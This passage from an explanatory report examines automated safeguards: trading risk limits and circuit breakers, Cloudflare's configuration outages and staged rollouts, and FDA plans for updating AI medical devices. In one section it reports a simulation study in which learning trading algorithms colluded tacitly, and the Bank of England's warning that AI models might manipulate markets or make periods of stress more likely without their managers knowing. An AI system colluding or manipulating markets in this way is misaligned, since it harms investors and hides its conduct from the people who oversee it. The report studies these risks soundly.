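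The missing capital threshold probably mattered most. The account that accumulated the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but it was not enforced automatically, so people had to monitor it. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the malfunction. At that average rate, an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within a second, and one of $100 million within about 40 seconds. Knight might have needed the higher limit because the account also held positions from ordinary business.

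Limits on single orders would have done much less, because the average trade was for about 100 shares, an unremarkable size. The error was visible only in the total, or in a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight did have a price limit of 9.5 per cent from the best current quote, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening, and the 212 orders all arrived before then.

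The reviews and certification that the rule required did not reveal these gaps. Knight's staff reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied, largely by listing them and confirming that each one worked. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in live trading. It corrected that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The chief executive believed he was certifying compliance when he signed the certificate in March 2012. Yearly certification gives an executive a reason to ask questions, but the reports that Knight's chief executive relied on missed the same gaps as the reviews.

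Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Warnings and hard blocks

Citigroup's trading arm in London had checks between its traders and the market, but a trader could dismiss some of them. On 2 May 2022 one of its traders meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described what followed in final notices published in May 2024.

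Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The remaining $196 billion produced only warnings, which the trader overrode. A single pop-up window contained 711 messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could close the window without seeing the rest. Reading all the messages at five seconds each would have taken about an hour.

The order then went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the day. Before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion on European exchanges, less than one per cent of what had passed the checks. Share prices in several countries fell sharply for a short time, but the slow pace of the selling limited the damage. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the entire basket, and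 found that alerts from the firm's real-time monitoring took too long to reach someone who could act on them.

The case allows an unusually direct comparison of hard blocks and warnings, because both applied to the same mistake at the same moment. The hard blocks worked, while the warnings depended on the person who had just made the mistake. But this is only one case, and regulators do not publish notices about the warnings that traders heed. Hard blocks also sometimes stop a large order that the customer wants to place.

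The European Union's rules for trading algorithms address that problem by requiring a second person to approve exceptions. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. If a firm wants to send an order that these limits have blocked, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. Firms may override the limits only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

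RTS 6 also covers the stages before and after an order:

- **Testing.** The firm must test an algorithm before deploying it or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from live trading. A designated senior person authorises the deployment, and the firm first runs the algorithm within preset limits on the instruments, orders, positions and venues involved.
- **Repetition.** After an algorithm has run a predetermined number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it on again.
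- **Monitoring.** Staff must watch trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event.
- **Kill functionality.** As an emergency measure, the firm must be able to cancel at once any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues.
- **Annual self-assessment.** Risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors examine it and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

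Several of these rules address Knight's faults. The repetition limit would probably have stopped Power Peg if Knight had applied it to the router, and a proper stress test might have shown that the monitoring screen fell behind. Five seconds is a long delay for an alert, because Knight averaged about 7,400 trades in that time. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought before pressing one.

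### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The checks described so far apply to one firm's orders. On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, although the order that set off the fall was intentional. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the report's executive summary.

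At 2:32 p.m., on a day when worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company wanted to protect shares it held against a further fall. It set its program to target a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, which used people as well as programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

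High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They usually hold only a few contracts at a time, so they soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This trading raised the volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The 9 per cent rule still required the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume.

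A slow overseer cannot stabilize this kind of feedback loop. The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, including 1.7 per cent in the final 15 seconds. By then the value of the waiting buy orders had dropped to $58 million, less than one per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell when the price falls to a chosen level. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), an earlier report by the same two agencies, explains that the rule pauses trading when the next stop-loss orders would set off a cascade that moved the price more than a set distance. For the E-Mini, that distance was 6 points, or about 0.6 per cent. The rule had already been triggered several times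 in the 2008 financial crisis.

Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and prices might have risen without the pause. But the timing supports it, because buying interest grew during the five seconds and prices then rose even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

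### Why one firm's limits were not enough

No single firm's limits would have reliably prevented the crash. The fund company's order was neither a typing error nor beyond its means, so a credit check would have let it through. The Market Access Rule, adopted six months later, would not have covered the sale, because it applies to securities and the E-Mini is a future. A minimum price in the selling program would probably have slowed the fall, and the two agencies concluded that programs that ignore price are dangerous. But such a limit would have restrained only this seller. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit".

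Later evidence complicated the official account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the fall remains disputed.

Some of the firms' own limits worsened the fall in stock prices. As prices plunged, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could consider whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they had not yet heard of. Some firms returned to trading by hand, but they could follow only a few stocks while volume rose almost tenfold. Many others withdrew from the market. These decisions were prudent for each firm, but together they removed most of the buyers.

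The stocks therefore went through a second crisis while the futures were already recovering. Some orders met only stub quotes, which were prices far from the market that dealers posted because exchange rules required them always to quote some price. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening but let those below the 60 per cent threshold stand, so an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the 2:40 price got nothing back.

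Exchanges also responded differently, and a pause at one exchange does not stop a stock from trading at another. When prices moved quickly, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the affected stocks while other venues carried on. Some market participants told the CFTC and SEC that this removed buyers from the market, because orders went elsewhere instead of waiting. Others thought the slower trading attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling.

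### Price bands and market-wide breakers

The first reform, in June 2010, therefore applied to every market at once. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. Such a rule takes effect only after the extreme trade has happened, and a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

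In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, called limit up-limit down, along with new market-wide breakers, according to its investor bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Limit up-limit down prevents trades outside a moving price band. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes how the band is set. A central computer calculates a reference price from the average of the last five minutes' trades and updates it when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent. For most of the day, the band extends 5 per cent above and below the reference price for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares.

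Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $100, so it can trade between $95 and $105. If sellers lower their best offer to $95 and buyers bid less than that, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading can continue at $95, and the limit state ends if buyers take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it on all markets for five minutes, then reopens trading with an auction. The 15-second wait distinguishes a brief shortage of buyers from a lasting change in what people think the share is worth.

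Because the band follows the price, it catches sudden moves but not steady ones. A share that fell by 1 per cent a minute would stay about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, or somewhat more because the reference price updates in steps. It could therefore lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without touching a 5 per cent band.

The market-wide circuit breakers depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops all US stock trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 per cent, but neither stops trading near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

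The evidence for the price bands is mixed. Moise and Flaherty, economists at the SEC, found fewer pauses in large companies' shares than under the 2010 rule, but more in other shares. They found no overall reduction in cancelled trades, which they used as a stand-in for clearly erroneous trades, although exchanges also cancel trades for other reasons. After pauses, prices tended to return to the earlier band, which suggests that many pauses came from a temporary lack of orders rather than news about the company.

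### More than a thousand halts in one morning

The bands faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese shares. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10 per cent below Friday's close. The SEC staff studied the day in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the study's main findings.

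The bands produced 1,278 trading halts that day. An SEC official said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* that more than 80 per cent involved exchange-traded products. These products are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a single share. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports halts in 327 of them, so trading in each stopped about three times on average.

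Halts are a particular problem for these funds. Specialised traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper, the fund or the shares, and selling the other. To do so they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade both. The New York Stock Exchange opened many stocks late that morning, because people help run its opening on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Traders therefore had to guess the value of many funds, and every halt in a fund also stopped them from buying it when it was cheap. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair saying that some of these products appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

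The late openings and halts do not explain everything. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in funds to trading volume surging while buyers and sellers withdrew. The halts were therefore partly a result of the trouble, even if they then made pricing harder.

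The market-wide breaker had a different problem. It relied on the S&P 500 index, which still used Friday's closing price for every New York-listed stock that the exchange had not yet opened. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent at its lowest, while shares in the largest fund tracking it had fallen 8 per cent. The breaker's threshold was 7 per cent, so it did not trigger. It is uncertain whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, but the people who set the threshold had intended one for a fall as large as the fund's.

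Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that exchanges' inconsistent responses had made the day worse, and that the exchanges then moved to align their procedures. A later change to the plan stopped other venues from resuming trading in a halted stock before its main exchange reopened it.

### Rushing to trade before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also affect trading. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt have a reason to sell beforehand, and their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave an early theoretical account of it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. In the model, the breaker lowers prices, raises volatility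 as the threshold approaches and makes the market more likely to reach it.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when the index fell by 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. On both days the index fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule at once. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so it is unclear how much the rule added to the fall, but because the thresholds were so close together, investors had an obvious reason to sell before the market closed for the day.

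The American breakers have a wider gap between their first two thresholds, which are 7 and 13 per cent. They stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market did not reach the second threshold on any of them. A working group of exchanges and market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That conclusion rests on only four halts, and the exchanges were assessing a mechanism they run themselves. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) studied a larger number of pauses in single stocks on Nasdaq and found that they helped the market settle on a price, but that volatility was higher and trading more costly afterwards.

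These results support halts that are rare, identical on all venues and triggered by current prices, but they do not establish the right threshold. A narrower price band stops a crash earlier, but it also interrupts ordinary trading more often and gives traders more reason to anticipate a halt.

### Trading algorithms that learn

The testing rules in RTS 6 assume that an algorithm stays the same between updates, or at least that someone knows when it has changed substantially. A program that keeps learning from its own trades may have no clear point at which the firm must retest it. Limits at the firm's gate still work regardless of what produced the order, just as runtime monitors still work for learned controllers. Knight's router, for example, would have needed the same capital limit if it had been a learning system.

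Such limits do not cover harmful strategies made up of ordinary orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, placed learning programs in a simulated market and let each one seek its own profit. The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. In some conditions, each learned to punish others that traded too aggressively. In others, all of them wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading after a few bad results. Cautious trading means smaller orders, so a limit on order size would not have detected either pattern. Real markets contain many more kinds of traders than the simulation, and the study does not show that such collusion already happens in them.

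The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025 in *Financial Stability in Focus*, its assessment of AI in the financial system. It warned that models might facilitate collusion or manipulation without their human managers intending it or knowing about it, and that they might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee also warned that many firms could rely on similar models and respond to a shock in the same way, as firms did in 2010 when they withdrew together.

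The committee was describing possibilities, and fully autonomous systems appeared to be uncommon. In a survey of British financial firms that the Bank and the FCA published in November 2024, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The figures are self-reported and cover all of finance, not only trading.

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to these systems. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how trading firms were meeting the British version of RTS 6, which has no separate rules for algorithms that learn. In the United States, CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that their existing obligations apply whether or not they use AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, added a discussion of AI agents to its oversight report in December 2025.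 It listed several risks, including agents acting without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user intended.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, had made more specific proposals in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the Deep?*, arguing that firms should constrain learning algorithms with tight risk and stop-loss limits, monitor their output for manipulation and test them in simulated markets alongside other algorithms. These simulations could show how programs behave together, which would address the weakness that the Flash Crash exposed. But a firm does not know how its competitors' programs work, and if those programs also learn, they can change after the test.

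## A web filter that updates itself every five minutes: Cloudflare's 2025 outage

Cloudflare is an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) estimates that it routes roughly 20 per cent of global web traffic. Its machines, in hundreds of cities, receive each request, filter it and pass it on. One filter, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score every request on whether it seems to come from a person or an automated program (a bot). Website owners decide in advance how to act on the scores, for example by blocking any request that looks automated.

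The model scores each request using features, which are individual traits of the traffic. A configuration file lists them. In November 2025 a database query generated a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's software sent it to every machine on the network. The model scored millions of requests a second, so people could check only the files, not the scores. A team working in shifts could look at all 288 files a day, but it would probably soon start approving them without reading them.

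Slower updates would make the filter less safe in another way, because attackers change their methods quickly. If each update waited a day for approval, a new kind of bot would have an extra day before the filter could adapt to it. IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #2* (2026) cites a Google report on an AI framework that turns security patches into working attacks without human involvement. The newsletter also attributes some recent outages to companies rushing to install patches.

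### 18 November 2025

Most of what is known about the outage comes from Cloudflare, mainly from *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a report by its chief executive (Prince, 2025). ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, saw error pages that fit this account, but measurements from outside the network cannot confirm what happened inside it.

An improvement to a database led to the outage. The data behind the feature file sat in underlying tables, which users normally reached through a second set of tables. When users asked which columns a table had, the database listed only the columns in the second set. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making the underlying tables visible too, so that they could control each user's access more precisely. The query that built the feature file did not specify which set to use, so on the updated parts of the database it returned columns from both, and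 duplicate entries ended up in the file.

The proxy, the software that handles each request, accepted at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance. About 60 were normally in use, but the faulty file exceeded the limit. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so the duplication must have gone further. The newer version of the proxy could not handle the error and crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people. The Pragmatic Engineer lists ChatGPT, Spotify, Uber and X among the services affected.

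At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large ones. By coincidence, the company's status page also went down, and because it ran on separate infrastructure, this made an attack seem more likely.

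| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Staff begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | Staff switch two dependent services to an older proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and distribution of new files |
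| 14:30 | A good file is in place across the network |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The report gives two starting times, 11:20 in its opening and 11:28 in its timeline. Counting from either, the main failure lasted a little over three hours, although the company later said it lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

The automated test detected the failure within minutes, but people took two hours to find the cause. Meanwhile, the system produced about 35 files before staff stopped it. If they had stopped distribution just after a good file, while good and bad files were still alternating, the network would probably have kept running. But the engineers did not yet suspect the files, because they first saw symptoms in Workers KV, a data storage service that depends on the proxy.

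### What a machine should do when it reaches a limit

The proxy enforced its hard limit of 200 features, which kept memory use within bounds. But nobody had chosen a safe response for when a file exceeded the limit, so Cloudflare's newer proxy crashed. Auto GCAS, by contrast, pulls an F-16 up when the aircraft is about to cross its safety bound.

In a plan published that December, Cloudflare (2025) identified two design changes that could have contained the fault. The software that read the file could have fallen back on validated default settings, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot filter failed. The company had also trusted the file because its own systems had produced it, and it now planned to check such files as strictly as customer input.

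Engineers distinguish three ways to handle a failure like this:

| Rule | What the filter does when it cannot use a new file | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | Continues with the last file that worked | It misses attacks that have appeared since |
| Fail open | Lets traffic through without scoring it | Bots get in |
| Fail closed | Refuses the traffic | Nobody gets in |

Under the rules Cloudflare adopted after the outage, a service fails stale if it can, meaning that it keeps using its old data. Otherwise it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot filter would therefore keep its old file or, if that were unavailable, let traffic through.

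Failing open can let malicious traffic through. During the November outage, some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare to keep their websites available. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that experts warned these customers may have exposed themselves to the malicious traffic that Cloudflare normally blocks. For a service that checks who may enter, failing closed is usually better. Access, Cloudflare's login service for company applications, turned away most people who tried to log in that day rather than letting them in unchecked.

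The machine also has to recognise that a new file is bad before it can fall back on the old one. A file with 201 features is easy to reject because it exceeds the limit of 200. But the same check would have passed a file with 120 features, half of them duplicates, or a file of normal length that listed misleading features.

### 5 December 2025: a kill switch causes an outage

After the November outage, Cloudflare's first plans included adding more kill switches that could turn off a feature across the whole network, but an existing kill switch caused another outage on 5 December.

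That week the developers of React, a widely used framework for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. TechInformed reports that the developers rated its severity 10.0, the maximum. To protect its customers, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Cloudflare (2025) says it released this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch, using a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

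Nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. The older proxy skipped the rule as instructed, but then failed when it looked for the skipped rule's results. This bug had gone unnoticed for years. The proxy returned errors from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC for customers who used it with a standard set of firewall rules. Their websites accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

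Alerts arrived within three minutes, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. They probably found the cause faster than in November because someone had just made a deliberate change, whereas the November change was in a database far from where the first symptoms appeared.

In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein defends kill switches as a way to handle surprises. But he notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure. He also warns against inferring a decline in reliability from two outages in less than a month, because clusters are normal even when accidents happen at random. If 12 accidents are scattered at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 18,600.

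In both outages, however, Cloudflare sent a configuration change to its whole network within seconds, without first trying it on a small part. It had begun to fix this after the November outage but had not finished by the second.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Cloudflare already released new software in stages. A new version went first to its own staff and then to growing shares of its customers, starting with those on the free service. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues describe how automated checks control the process. Engineers choose measures of their service's health, such as the share of requests that end in a server error, which might have to stay below 0.1 per cent. If a measure worsens where the new version is running, the system restores the old version without waiting for a person. Engineers also replay data from past incidents to see how quickly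 the checks would have reacted.

Configuration changes bypassed these stages. On 19 December Cloudflare announced a repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", to put them through the same process. Cloudflare (2026) declared the programme complete on 1 May. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. The company says this covers most internal configuration changes. Cloudflare can make these changes on its own authority, while makers of medical devices need a regulator's approval for many of their updates. Microsoft describes a similar process for code and configuration in its Azure cloud service.

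A staged rollout works only if its early stages reveal the fault, and Knight Capital's did not. Whether they do depends largely on which machines are updated first. The December bug affected only the older proxy, so a first stage made up entirely of machines running the newer one would have missed it.

The health measures must also detect the kind of harm a faulty file can cause. In November the older proxy scored every visitor as a bot without producing server errors, so a check that counted only server errors would have let the faulty file through on these machines. To catch it, someone would have had to decide beforehand to monitor the bot scores or the share of visitors turned away.

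### What a first stage of 1 per cent saves and costs

Suppose a network handles 10 million requests a second and a bad update makes every request fail on the machines that receive it. If it takes 11 minutes to notice and reverse the update, sending it everywhere at once causes 6.6 billion failures. Sending it first to 1 per cent of the machines causes 66 million failures and leaves 99 per cent of the traffic unaffected.

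Automatic checks can shorten the 11 minutes. A check might, for example, reverse the update when more than 0.1 per cent of requests over the last ten minutes have failed. If there were no other errors, an update that broke every request would cross that threshold in 0.6 seconds, plus the time needed to collect the data. One that broke 1 request in 500 would take five minutes, and one that broke fewer than 1 in 1,000 would never cross it.

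The price is that good updates also arrive later. Suppose that the update goes to 1 per cent of the machines, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent, with the same wait between stages:

| Wait between stages | Time until all machines have the update | Average delay per machine | Faults that the first stage catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | More than 1 request in 100 fails |
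| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | More than 1 in 500 fails |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | More than 1 in 1,000 fails |

A 24-minute delay hardly matters against an attack that lasts for weeks, but it could let through most of an attack that lasts half an hour. Machines waiting for the new file would still have the previous one, so they would miss only what is new. If each file took 30 minutes to roll out and a new one came every five minutes, six versions would also be rolling out at once, making it harder to tell which one had caused a problem.

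Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are bad and how often they are urgent. The filter produces about 105,000 files a year. Suppose that one of them would cause a three-hour outage and that one in 1,000 is needed to stop a new attack. With ten-minute waits, staging prevents nearly all of the three-hour outage but adds 24 minutes of exposure on each of 105 occasions, or 42 hours in total. Staging is then worthwhile only if an hour of outage is more than 14 times as harmful as an hour of the attacks that the older file misses. With one-minute waits, the added exposure falls to about four hours and the threshold falls to 1.4 times. One-minute stages would also have caught a file that crashed the proxy. Short stages therefore look better for updates this frequent, even though they miss subtler faults.

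### 20 February 2026: a clean-up task deletes too much

The repair programme contributed to the next major outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a service for customers who bring their own internet addresses. Cloudflare announces these addresses to other networks in blocks called prefixes, so that traffic can reach the customer. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. Manual changes to a live system are risky, so engineers automated the removals as part of Code Orange.

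The new task was supposed to request a list of the prefixes awaiting deletion. It sent the name of the filter, "pending_delete", without a value, so the server returned every prefix. The task then began deleting them all. Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC it withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, which made some customers' services unreachable.

An engineer found the task and stopped it. This limited the damage because the task was removing prefixes gradually, at about 22 a minute, and would have needed almost two and a half more hours to remove the rest. If the change had reached every prefix within seconds, as in the two earlier outages, nobody could have stopped it in time.

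The tests had covered the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data by itself. A limit on deletions would have helped even though nobody foresaw the bug. If the task normally removed ten prefixes at a time, for example, a cap of 50 would have stopped it in just over two minutes. Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly.

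Stopping the task did not restore the deleted settings. The programme was building a system to roll back this kind of data quickly, but it was not yet in use. Some customers restored their own prefixes through Cloudflare's website. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to reinstall those settings on every machine. They finished at 23:03. The company says the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but its own timeline gives an hour less. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that a known risk remains until its fix is ready, however urgently people are working on it.

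### Emergency access and the record since

People also need access to the controls when the system fails. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, which kept some staff from the tools they needed during both 2025 outages. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare test for bots that failed when the proxy did.

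The programme therefore created backup access to 18 key services. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using it. Regular drills like this help maintain the emergency skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. Staff still need those skills when rollback is automatic. Cloudflare notes that in another of its release systems, every automatic halt blocks other configuration changes until a person has found the cause.

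Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both 2025 outages, but public evidence for that claim is still weak. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a review of the year's major outages up to mid-November, describes only the February outage at Cloudflare. But Prince called the November 2025 outage the company's worst since 2019, so several months without another of that size would not be unusual even if the repairs had achieved nothing. Tech Times reports that a hardware fault in June 2026 affected only Dallas and lasted 20 minutes, but that fault did not test how Cloudflare rolls out configuration. In the same week, a fault in how Cloudflare bundled some websites' security certificates returned two days after engineers had fixed it, and the second repair took about ten hours.

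## Medical devices that change after approval: authorising updates in advance

A medical device in the United States needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges it on evidence for one version. A program that reads X-rays may improve if its maker retrains it on new images, but each retraining produces a slightly different product. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

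The FDA could review every significant change separately. It aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to respond. A maker that retrained its program every month would have about three applications pending at any time, and hospitals would be using a model at least three months old. But if makers could update at will, the original review would soon mean little.

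Since December 2022, US law has let FDA authorise future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device. The maker describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without a new application.

### What a plan contains

Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Title 21 of the U.S. Code), a change to a device needs no new application if it is "consistent with" an authorised plan. FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker cannot sell an unsafe or ineffective device on the promise of improving it later.

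Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. Under the statute, a competitor must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, not with a version the maker has since changed under a plan. This keeps changes FDA has not reviewed from becoming the baseline for the next product.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects from makers of devices that use AI. The current edition, from August 2025, has the same title and keeps the plan's three parts. The first part describes each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it will apply to all devices or only to some hospitals or patients. The second is a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model, with pass marks fixed beforehand. If a new version fails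 for a reason the maker cannot resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including their effects on the device's other software and hardware.

The FDA asks makers to test a new version of a device against both the original and the latest version. If makers tested only against the latest version, small losses could add up. If each version were allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90 per cent to 70 per cent without any update failing its test.

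The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which FDA can seize.

### A change inside the plan and one outside it

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to make it work with additional X-ray machines. The maker does both, meets the plan's targets and releases the new version without asking FDA again.

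Then the maker uses the same images to train the model to recognise a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan did not mention it, so the maker needs a new authorisation. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point to a flowchart that FDA provides for such decisions. It starts with two conditions: the plan must list the change, and the maker must have carried it out according to the protocol. FDA's other examples show how these conditions work:

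| Device | Change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion program for doctors | Runs on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Yes |
| Skin-lesion program for doctors | Becomes available to patients directly | No, the plan does not list it |
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Also predicts instability in advance | No, the plan does not list it |
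| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retrained for a listed group of patients, but tested against a different reference standard | No, the maker did not follow the protocol |

The monitor's maker discovered the new ability by accident while retraining the model. An improvement like this can fall outside the plan because FDA has not reviewed how the maker would test it.

FDA's examples use letters in place of numerical pass marks. Suppose the original feeding-tube program finds 85 per cent of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity to be above 88 per cent. If the new version finds 460 of 500 misplaced tubes, it passes, with a sensitivity of 92 per cent and an interval of about 89.6 to 94.4 per cent. Finding 92 of 100 would give the same sensitivity, but the new version would fail because the interval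 would start at about 87 per cent.

The supply of test cases therefore limits how quickly such a device can change. If 2 per cent of tubes are misplaced, the maker needs about 25,000 X-rays to collect 500 cases. At 1,000 X-rays a week, that takes almost six months. The maker could retrain the model overnight, but would not know whether the new version was better until it had enough cases to test it.

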